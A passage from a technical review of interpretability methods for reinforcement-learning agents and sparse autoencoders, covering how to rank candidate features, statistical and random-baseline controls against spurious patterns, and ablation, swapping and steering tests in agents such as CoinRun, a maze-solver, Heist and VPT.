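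*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses a stricter naming stage. The researchers fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was nearly always present when the feature was active. For OpenVLA, they chose names using nine tasks from each of three LIBERO collections, with 12 starting positions per task. The names then had to reach a precision of at least 0.9 from eight new starting positions and on a tenth task. Some SAE features passed, but no single neuron, random direction or feature from an untrained copy of the network did.

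A linear monitor that used the named features detected failing runs about as accurately as one that used all the activations. On held-out runs of π0.5, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for all the activations, and its false-alarm rate was 3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent. The monitor's score divides exactly into contributions from each feature, so the features can be ranked for a person to examine. However, a feature can contribute to an alarm without influencing the robot. On a physical robot, the main monitors' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When a language model explained failures using the monitor's records, it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

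The researchers therefore tested separately whether features influence actions, by holding individual features at a high activation. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, one feature was active before movements in a particular direction, but holding it high reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent, the opposite of what the correlation suggested. A ranking by events or outcomes can thus find an influential feature without showing how it affects the agent's actions.

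### Starting from behaviour

All these methods require someone to choose an output, an event or an outcome in advance. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) instead began by finding out what their agent does. The agent lives in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 × 96 squares with food, water and predators. It sees only 9 × 11 squares at a time and has a recurrent memory of 512 units. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Whenever it dies, the program generates a new arena.

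The researchers divided long rollouts into phases and found that the agent first explores in loops around its starting point and later travels more directly between food patches it has already visited. They then fitted a statistical model to its choices of patch and found that it preferred patches it had visited recently and patches where it had seen more food, and avoided those where it had met predators.

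Simmons-Edler and colleagues turned to the memory units only after this. They trained linear decoders on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. The decoders predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its current activations, and did so better than a baseline based on its average movement. They interpret this as implicit planning.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The agent was also trained to predict its own current position, and without that training the decoders did no better than the baseline. Current position could also explain some of the decoders' success, since an agent near the edge of the arena can only move inwards. The researchers did not change the activations to see whether the agent then went somewhere else. In a later account of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe the agent's plans for revisiting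 food patches hundreds of steps ahead, but the decoding results do not extend that far.

The behavioural analysis is useful even if the agent does not plan. After about 20,000 training updates, the agent abruptly stopped waiting near its starting point and began to travel much further, which suggests comparing versions of the network saved before and after that change. The agent also switches from exploring to revisiting within an episode, and a search could look for units whose activity changes at that point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded positions instead.

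### Costs and blind spots

| Starting point | Main cost | What it can overlook | Bearing on causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | About ten gradient calculations per frame | Effects on other outputs, or effects that build up over many steps | Comes from the network's own computation, but depends on the baseline |
| Prediction errors | Little beyond the recorded rewards and values | Ordinary decisions, and good results reached for bad reasons | Identifies frames, not the patterns responsible |
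| Events and outcomes | Hundreds or thousands of rollouts, often with labels | Whatever the chosen events or outcomes do not capture | Correlation until someone edits the feature |
| Behaviour | Long rollouts and a person's time | Different computations that produce the same behaviour | Correlation until someone edits the activations |

Of these guides, attribution is the most closely tied to causation, because it traces how the network computes an output from its activations. But it describes only one frame at a time, and an agent that turns left now to reach food 80 steps later may have no single output that represents the plan. Events and behavioural phases cover longer periods, but they are limited by how they are labelled. For example, Jin and colleagues point out that a method based on the path of a robot's hand would not detect an object slipping if the hand kept moving normally.

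With robots, testing a feature takes much more computing time than ranking it. Jin and colleagues ran five rollouts per task for each feature they edited, or 200 rollouts per feature across 40 tasks. A ranking that moves a few influential features to the top can save a lot of computing time, even if it often gets their order wrong.

An easy first step with Leela Chess Zero is to find positions where the network's own evaluation differs most from the evaluation after a long tree search. A researcher can then attribute the difference between the policy's scores for two candidate moves to the activations of an early block, and see which of that block's NMF factors contribute most.

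## Why do automated searches return spurious patterns, and what controls catch them?

A list of candidate patterns can contain some that play no part in the agent's computation, even after ranking by attribution, events or behaviour. These spurious patterns have several causes, and a control that catches one kind can miss another. For instance, recording more games removes coincidences but not correlations that the game itself produces.

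### Objects that appear together

In AlphaZero's first block, an activation centred on e4 depends only on e4 and the eight squares around it. Yet McGrath and colleagues found distant pieces on the covariance maps of such activations. One such activation responds to pawns on d3, e3 and f3 with the six squares in front of them empty, but its map also shows rooks on a1 and a8. The rooks appear because this pawn arrangement occurs mainly in certain openings, before the rooks have left their corners.

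Suppose, for example, that the pawn pattern occurs in 10 per cent of positions, and that a rook stands on a1 in 90 per cent of those positions and in half of all other positions. If the activation is 5 with the pattern and 0 without it, its average is 0.83 when there is a rook on a1 and 0.11 when there isn't. The covariance between the activation and the rook's presence on a1 is 0.18, although the activation never depends on a1. A larger sample would make the estimate of this covariance more precise but wouldn't bring it to zero.

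The network's design rules out the rooks here, because a1 and a8 lie outside the nine squares. This argument works only in the first few blocks, because from the fourth block on, an activation can depend on any square on the board.

A more general control is to compare inputs that differ in one respect. A researcher could take positions with a rook on a1, remove the rook and run the network again. The input also contains the seven preceding positions and the castling rights, so the researcher has to edit those too. If the activation stays the same across a few hundred pairs, it does not respond to the rook.

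In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. "Understanding RL Vision" uses this to explain why attributions sometimes have an unexpected sign. If the value function should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

| What is visible | Coin +1, wall +1 | Coin +3, wall −1 |
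|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

If the agent only sees the two together, nothing in training favors one solution over the other. With the second solution, attribution would correctly show the wall lowering the value function, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent treats walls as a danger. The researchers' best guess is that such correlations explain a frame in which the channel for saws had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it.

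The control is to generate levels that separate the two objects, with some coins far from any long wall and some long walls without a coin. The last two rows of the table then have different results. If a probe for coins actually depends on walls, its accuracy would also drop sharply on these levels. However, such frames are unlike anything in training, so the agent may respond to them in ways that never occur in normal play. Retraining the agent on the changed levels avoids that problem but produces a different agent. Retraining can therefore show whether the pattern depends on the two objects appearing together, but it can't show what the original network computes.

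### Too many comparisons

A search that compares every pattern with every concept finds some matches by chance. As an invented example, suppose a researcher tests each of AlphaZero's 720 NMF factors against each of 100 chess concepts, which makes 72,000 tests, and that 200 of the links are real. At a threshold of p = 0.001, suppose the tests detect 80 per cent of the real links, while each unrelated pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The search then returns 160 true hits and about 72 false ones from the other 71,800 pairs. About 31 per cent of the hits are false, even though each would look convincing by itself.

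The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This makes even one false hit unlikely, but it also discards most of the real links. For a search that only has to produce leads, it makes more sense to limit the share of hits that are false, called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
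2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate q, such as 0.05.
3. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is no greater than kq/m.
4. Keep the first k results.

The table applies each rule to the example, assuming that all the real links are equally strong.

| Rule | Threshold for p | True hits | False hits | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 197 | 3,590 | 95% |
| Stricter fixed threshold | 0.001 | 160 | 72 | 31% |
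| False discovery rate of 5% | 0.000085 | 116 | 6 | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 0.0000007 | 41 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

Retesting the hits on new games works even better, if there are enough games. If the researcher retests the 232 hits from the second row on a fresh sample of the same size, with a threshold of 0.01, about 150 of the true hits pass and, on average, fewer than one of the false hits does. This requires twice as much data. The rooks on a1 and a8 would also pass, because the new games have the same openings.

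These calculations count only the tests that the researcher reports. Someone who tries five different factor counts, three layers and several random starts, then reports the clearest result, has made many more comparisons than the final table shows. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways, and factors that share channels may not meet that condition. A version that allows any dependence would make the thresholds in this example about 12 times stricter.

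### Frames that are not independent

All these corrections assume that the p-values are right. The p-values are usually wrong if the researcher treats the frames of a rollout as independent. An activation and a concept that both change slowly can drift together for hundreds of frames by chance, and each of those frames then counts as separate evidence.

For two unrelated series, a standard approximation gives the number of independent observations that n frames are worth:

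n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation between an activation in one frame and the same activation in the next, and r₂ is the same correlation for the concept. The formula assumes that each correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each further frame, so a correlation of 0.99 takes 69 frames to halve. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.99, then r₁r₂ is about 0.98, and 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The correlation between activation and concept needed to pass a 5 per cent test then rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

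In the example with 72,000 tests, a researcher who assumed 10,000 independent frames would accept any correlation above 0.033 at the 0.001 threshold. With only 100 independent observations, about 74 per cent of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.033 by chance, giving some 53,000 false hits instead of 72.

The formula contains the product of r₁ and r₂, so a slowly changing activation does not raise the risk of a spurious correlation if the concept changes at random from frame to frame. But the formula understates that risk if both series have a trend within every episode. For example, AlphaZero's input includes a counter of the moves played so far. An activation that merely followed this counter would correlate with the number of pieces left, the number of open files and anything else that changes steadily during a game.

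The first control is to split the data by episode, so that all frames from one game or level go into either the search set or the test set. Researchers should also resample whole episodes, not single frames, when they estimate the uncertainty of a correlation. Splitting each episode by time, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did with their foraging agent, is a weaker control, because both parts come from the same arena.

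The second control is to shift the concept's values by a random number of frames, wrap the end round to the beginning and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how large a correlation the two series produce when they are no longer aligned but each keeps its slow drift. With an autocorrelation of 0.99 between adjacent frames, the shift should be at least 300 frames, by which point the autocorrelation has fallen to about 0.05. A rollout of 10,000 frames allows only about 33 shifts that far apart, too few to support a p-value near 0.000085. Many short episodes are therefore more useful here than a single long one.

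Shifting also destroys trends, so it can make an activation that only tracks the move number look meaningful. To catch this, the researcher can pair the activations from one game with the concept values from another game at the same move number. Any correlation that remains must come from what games have in common at that stage, not from the position on the board.

### Structure that comes from the method

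NMF returns as many factors as the user asks for, whatever the table contains. A simple control is to shuffle each channel's values separately across the rows and factorise the result. Every channel keeps its distribution, but the channels no longer vary together. If NMF reconstructs the real table no better than the shuffled one, the search has not found any recurring combinations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE kept its random starting values:

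- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions of the features are random and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random.

The table shows results for one type of SAE with 160 features active at a time, averaged over three training runs. Probing accuracy is how often the single best feature correctly identifies a labelled concept, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

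| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. These predictions were right 88 per cent of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90 per cent for the fully trained one. Descriptions of soft-frozen features included "terms related to measurements and quantities". A readable label is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned a direction the network uses.

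Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines match trained SAEs, which slightly overstates these results because different baselines come closest on different measures. The frozen decoder does well at probing but poorly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. In tests across three layers of two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the tests probably missed some real differences.

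The soft-frozen version is also not fully random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to learn. But Korznikov and colleagues tested stricter limits, and at 0.95, which leaves only about 10 per cent free, the editing score was still 0.68. They hypothesise that so many random directions can be combined to reconstruct almost anything, and that the encoder mainly learns which ones to pick.

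When probes used the best five features, the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by 3 to 8 per cent, so groups of random features did nearly as well as groups of trained ones. This weakens a possible defence of SAEs, that their features carry meaning in groups. Researchers also usually label and edit features individually. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

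They also trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAEs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so SAEs tend to miss rare patterns, as NMF does.

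Another baseline is a copy of the agent with random weights. If the same search finds equally good patterns there, the patterns do not show what the agent has learned. This happened with the agents that learned to pick up objects from a compressed image code. Korznikov and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, in which SAEs found features in language models with random weights. Such features can still be meaningful. An untrained chess network still receives the whole board, and random layers can make some facts about it easier to predict. McGrath and colleagues point out that each block of even an untrained AlphaZero network gives a probe more than twice as many numbers to work with as the raw input does.

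For Leela Chess Zero, a reasonable minimum is to run the search on the trained network and on a copy with random weights, then repeat it with a random dictionary of the same size. The copy shows what training the agent contributed, and the random dictionary shows what fitting the dictionary contributed.

### Measures that cannot tell good from bad

Random baselines score so well partly because the measures themselves are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. One experiment ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For probing with the single best feature, two scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the table above is smaller than that, although those figures are averages of three runs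 on other SAEs. The measure may be too noisy to show how much better the trained SAE is.

Two of the six measures failed more basic checks. Both involve removing a few features and observing the effect on a classifier:

- Spurious correlation removal tests whether this corrects a deliberately biased classifier. On artificial data with known features, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 features, SAEs closer to the truth tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).
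- Targeted probe perturbation tests whether the removal damages a classifier for one category without damaging those for related categories. At the usual setting, which removes ten features, its scores had almost no correlation with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. When the test removed 50 or more features, scores fell as SAEs received more training.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using either. The best measure, a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, still had difficulty separating similar SAEs. Several other measures ranked a different design first in each of three training runs of the same four designs. The paper also cites a finding that only about 30 per cent of an SAE's features recur when it is trained again from different random starting values.

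The artificial data included a negative control, which tested for features too rare for an SAE of that size to be expected to learn. A sound measure should not give an SAE credit for doing well on these features. Targeted probe perturbation gave such credit, and its scores on the rare features tracked the SAEs' quality better than its scores on the features they were supposed to have learned. Researchers who study agents have no standard benchmark of this kind, but they can copy the design by planting known patterns in a table of activations and checking whether their search returns them.

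### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can also learn a concept itself, even if the network does not represent it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" always had the same arbitrary tag. A probe can only succeed at this task by memorising the labels.

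A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71 per cent and the hidden-layer probe about 93 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity, which was about 26 points for the linear probe and less than 5 for the hidden-layer probe. The hidden-layer probe's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

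*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) objects that researchers who want to estimate how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can find. This is correct, but someone looking for a mechanism needs to know more narrowly what information the agent can use. The agent's next layer may be unable to extract information that only a powerful probe can recover, so selectivity is more useful for choosing candidates.

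The random-number control that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero does not measure selectivity. No position appeared twice, so memorising the numbers could not help on the test set, and even a very powerful probe would have scored about zero. The control could reveal a mistake such as test data leaking into training, but not a probe that computes too much of the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would assign a random number to each combination of squares for the two kings. About 3,600 combinations are legal, and many appear in both training and test positions, so a probe that can memorise would score well above zero.

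### Labels that people read into examples

Once a search has returned a pattern, someone has to name it, usually from the frames in which it is strongest. If the top twenty frames all contain a saw, the pattern may detect saws, or the frames may be consecutive ones from a single slow pass by one saw. Taking at most one frame per episode rules out the second explanation. Another control is to count how often saws appear in randomly chosen frames. If they appear in 80 per cent of those, finding them in 16 of the top 20 is no evidence that the pattern detects saws.

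The examples that activate a pattern most strongly also don't show which similar inputs fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it and asked another language model to write ten similar texts. They call the share of new texts that also activated the feature its sensitivity. This test doesn't require a description of the feature, so a badly worded label cannot lower the score.

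Most features responded to most of the similar new texts, but a clear label did not guarantee that a feature would. Among 1,347 features with high scores for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of these texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. The new texts do not seem to be the cause. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it.

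Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, such as an algebra feature in place of a mathematics feature on texts about algebra. The true figures could be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that depended on longer passages, which removed 79 per cent of features in the largest SAEs.

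For an agent in a game with generated levels, the same test needs no language model. A researcher who thinks a pattern detects saws can generate several hundred new levels with saws in different places and count how often the pattern activates, then repeat the count on levels without saws to see how often it activates for something else. The person who writes the label should also see frames from the pattern's whole range of activation, and a second person should be able to predict from the label alone which new frames will activate the pattern.

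### The same methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took several methods that neuroscientists use to analyse brain activity and tested them on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They recorded the state of each of its 3,510 transistors and applied the methods to the recordings. Textbooks explain the processor in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and the decoding of instructions, so it was clear what a successful analysis should have found.

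Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they didn't process brightness. They were active in operations that happened to coincide with certain pixels, much as the rooks in AlphaZero's covariance maps correlate with certain pawns. In a brain, the same pattern might suggest that the cells process brightness.

NMF found components related to the processor's clock and to the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, and a person could label them correctly, but they reveal almost nothing about how the processor runs a game, because the clock drives every program in the same way. NMF tends to find large patterns, so it is likely to pick out a signal that reaches most of the chip. Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time and found some that stopped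 only one of the games, though it would be absurd to conclude that any of them was specifically for Donkey Kong.

A processor differs from a trained agent in ways that limit the comparison. Engineers designed the processor, which carries out instructions one after another, and each game's details are in a program stored outside the chip. An RL agent has no separate program, so whatever it has learned about the game must be in its weights. Its activations are also less likely to follow a single clock, although a factor that tracked AlphaZero's move counter would resemble a clock signal.

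The experiment is still worth copying on a small scale. Before searching a large agent, a researcher can run the same search on a small network with hand-set weights that plays a simple game by a known rule. If the search finds a timing signal but misses the rule, its results on the larger agent deserve little confidence.

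## How is a candidate pattern confirmed or rejected?

A pattern can pass every control for coincidence, correlated frames and artefacts of the search and still have no effect on what the agent does. To test for an effect, a researcher has to change the pattern inside the network and measure the agent's behaviour.

### Four tests

Suppose a search returns a direction that seems to detect saws in CoinRun. A researcher can test it in four ways, listed here by how strong a claim each test supports if the direction passes.

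1. Predict. The researcher writes down what the agent should do when the direction is active, such as jump within a few steps, and counts how often this happens on new levels. Success shows that the pattern goes with the behaviour beyond the frames that suggested it.
2. Remove. The researcher sets the direction to zero, or to its average, while the agent plays. If the agent starts running into saws, it was relying on the direction in those levels.
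3. Swap. The researcher runs the network on two frames with saws in different places and copies the direction's activations from one into the other. If the agent acts as though the saw had moved, the direction carries the saw's position to the choice of action.
4. Set. The researcher writes in a chosen value, which is also called steering. If the agent jumps when there is no saw, the direction is enough to cause a jump in that situation.

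According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), removal suggests that a feature is necessary on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. Neither result may hold elsewhere. For example, the agent may need a direction in levels full of saws but not in other levels, and a direction that triggers a jump on flat ground may do nothing in mid-air.

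Removal and steering are best used together. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses both on a language model. It steers the model from before RL by adding the directions of features that RL amplified. It also removes features from the model after RL by subtracting their contributions only at the words where they are naturally active.

Checking whether a pattern predicts the agent's behaviour is the easiest test and the least conclusive. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), the study of AlphaZero-style agents for Hex, used specially built boards on which a player wins by using a given concept. One concept was the bridge, a link between two pieces that the opponent cannot cut with a single move. But an agent could also have solved every bridge board by interrupting the opponent's nearly finished chain. By its own account, the paper also does not show that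 failing to recognise a concept on a board leads to a mistake in using it.

### Editing the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun researchers tested two of their attribution factors, one for saws and one for enemies moving left, by removing them. They edited the network's weights so that the agent could play whole levels without the removed factor.

Let v be a factor, which has one number for each of the layer's 32 channels, and let a be the 32 activations at one position. The edit uses the projection

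P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

Applied to a, it gives

Pa = a − ((v·a)/‖v‖²) v

The subtracted term is the part of a that points along v. The remainder, Pa, has no component in that direction, because v·Pa = v·a − v·a = 0.

With two channels and v = (3, 4), the projection turns the activations (6, 8) into (0, 0). But it also changes (5, 0), which might come from an unrelated object, to (3.2, −2.4), because v also uses the first channel. With v = (0, 1), the projection sets the second channel to zero and leaves (5, 0) unchanged. The CoinRun factors were close to the second case, so the edit was roughly equivalent to deleting the weights that read one channel.

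The researchers built P into the next convolutional layer, which has a 32 × 32 table of weights K for each position in its 5 × 5 filter, by replacing each K with PK. Since P is symmetric, aᵀ(PK) equals (Pa)ᵀK, so the edited layer gives the same output as the original layer would with v removed from its input. The CoinRun network has no connections that copy activations past a layer, so later layers don't receive v. AlphaZero does have such connections, so the same edit there would leave a copy of v in the input to later blocks.

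They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw factor removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy factor removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

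Failures at saws rose from 37 levels to 1,276, while other failures hardly changed. Each edit also works as a control for the other. If damaging the layer had made the agent worse overall, both edits would have increased both kinds of failure.

The enemy edit was less selective than the saw edit, since the number of levels in which the agent collided with enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97. Enemies can turn round, so the agent may have overlooked some of these while they were still moving left. The factor may also help detect enemies moving right. The researchers report that neither edit had a statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but this fits the results of the saw edit better than those of the enemy edit.

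The last row of the table shows how much of the agent's ability to detect saws the search had found. An agent that could not see saws would fail at them in about 32 per cent of levels. Removing the factor took the agent only about 39 per cent of the way to that failure rate. Repeating the editing procedure raised this to around 50 per cent before it began to harm other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws, which the search had missed. Without the comparison to invisible saws, the researchers could easily have taken the 34-fold rise in failures as evidence that they had found the agent's only saw detector.

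### Redirecting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied swapping and setting to an agent that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and picked 11 in which the active region moved with the cheese. The results of this method depend a good deal on which layers one inspects. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at early layers of the same kind of maze agent and found no channel that was active only at the cheese.

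For the swap, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should affect the agent's choice only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. They measured the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also weakly influence the agent in a way unrelated to the cheese's position.

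As a control, they repeated the swap with 11 other randomly chosen channels and averaged the change in action probabilities over all squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 candidates | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made the change larger only for the candidates. But the difference is small, and Mini and colleagues concede that they would expect a larger one if their hypothesis were entirely right. The averages include many corridor squares with only one sensible way forward, which may hide larger effects at junctions.

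Next, they set a single activation in one candidate, channel 55, to +5.5 at the place they wanted the mouse to go. The mouse often went there and ignored the cheese. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t steps on the direct path to the target:

(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

On mazes of 13 × 13 squares with no cheese, the average per-step probability over all targets was 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695. An agent that takes each correct step with a probability of 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and with 0.695 about 2.6 per cent. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest to reach.

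Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also uses mechanisms outside the 11 channels to find cheese, much as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting saws.

They also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, often just as if the cheese had been hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked when added but not when subtracted. One successful edit is therefore poor evidence that more of a direction always produces more of the behaviour.

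Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of their single-activation edit to redirect the agent better, which could make the edit look more effective than it is. More recent work separates tuning from evaluation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess network, chooses the strength on half of the puzzles and tests it on the other half. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which steers an agent in a small grid world towards one of two routes, chooses strengths on validation data and compares the results with those from a random direction.

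### An agent with several goals

Other researchers later studied an agent for Heist, a maze game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key to open locks on the way to a gem. They found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different average levels, although they had expected channels for particular objects, like the cheese channels.

The test used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. With its activations unchanged, the agent went for the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer made it choose the green key in 94 per cent, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52 per cent.

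The researchers suggest that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and that these activations move towards zero as it collects objects. Raising activations across the whole layer would then imitate a later stage of the game. This would explain why raising them leads the agent to the green key, but the researchers are unsure why lowering them leads it to the red one.

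A more targeted edit, which set the activations to zero in three regions of the maze, gave better support. The agent went to the remaining region every time. When the objects were moved, it still avoided the edited regions, whichever objects were in them. The edit seems to affect where the agent goes rather than which object it pursues. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the avoidance.

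Zero is a value these activations normally take, but most of the researchers' successful attempts to redirect the agent by setting one channel at one location required values above the 99.9th percentile of normal play. They therefore give the zeroing more weight. They also caution that the uniform shift may work through a route the agent does not normally use. The results come from one game and mostly from one saved version of the network.

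### A candidate that did poorly

VPT is a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, trained first on 70,000 hours of video of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. It includes a transformer whose 64 attention heads bring in information from earlier frames. *Mining the Diamond Miner* identified one head associated with attacking, the action the agent also uses to chop wood and mine stone. Removing that head changed the network's scores for attacking relative to other actions, but did not markedly affect how well the agent played.

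In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in finer detail. They recorded 300 frames in which the agent punches a villager it has mistaken for a tree and then starts chopping logs. Replaying the same frames gives the same action probabilities, so they could attribute any change to the edit. For every frame, they set each of the heads' 8,192 outputs to zero, one at a time. In the first attention layer, the outputs with the most influence on attacking belonged to the same head. But an edit made a meaningful difference only when the agent was undecided, not when the probability of attacking was already close to 0 or 100 per cent.

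Such a result has several possible readings.

Other parts of the network may do the same job as the part removed. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a language model, avoids removal because a representation may be split over several features, and because the model may recover the removed information from another position. Jucys and colleagues removed only single outputs. Removing the head together with the next most influential ones would be a better test.

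The head may register a decision that the network has made elsewhere, but the evidence suggests that this is not all it does, because removing the head changed the scores for attacking.

Counting how often VPT makes a diamond pickaxe is a weak test of a head's effect, because VPT makes one in only about 2 per cent of its games. By the usual calculation, a researcher would need about 2,300 games with the head and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1 per cent. At 15 minutes of processor time per game, this comes to about 1,150 hours. Jucys and colleagues measured action probabilities instead to avoid this much computation.

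Probabilities also have a drawback, because the same effect inside the network can change them by very different amounts. If an edit lowers the log-odds of attacking by 2, a probability of 50 per cent drops to 12 per cent, but one of 99.99 per cent drops only to 99.93 per cent. Jucys and colleagues found almost the same pattern with log probabilities and concluded that scaling does not explain it. This check works for probabilities near zero, where the logarithm would reveal a change. Near 100 per cent the logarithm hardly changes either, so log-odds would have been the better measure.

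For this head, the published tests do not decide between redundancy and a weak test. Both could be true.

### Objections to interventions

Editing a network can put it in a state that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many methods. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore the directions concerned, but others are harmful because they activate hidden pathways that can produce the behaviour the researcher predicted.

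A test can mislead if it sets a channel to a value that never occurs in normal play. Suppose a "saw" channel's activation, a, never exceeds 2 in normal play. A unit in the next layer computes max(0, a − 5), so it is always zero then, and any positive output would make jumping more likely. If a researcher sets the channel to 8, the unit's value becomes 3 and the agent jumps. The test appears to confirm that the channel causes jumping, although it never does so in normal play.

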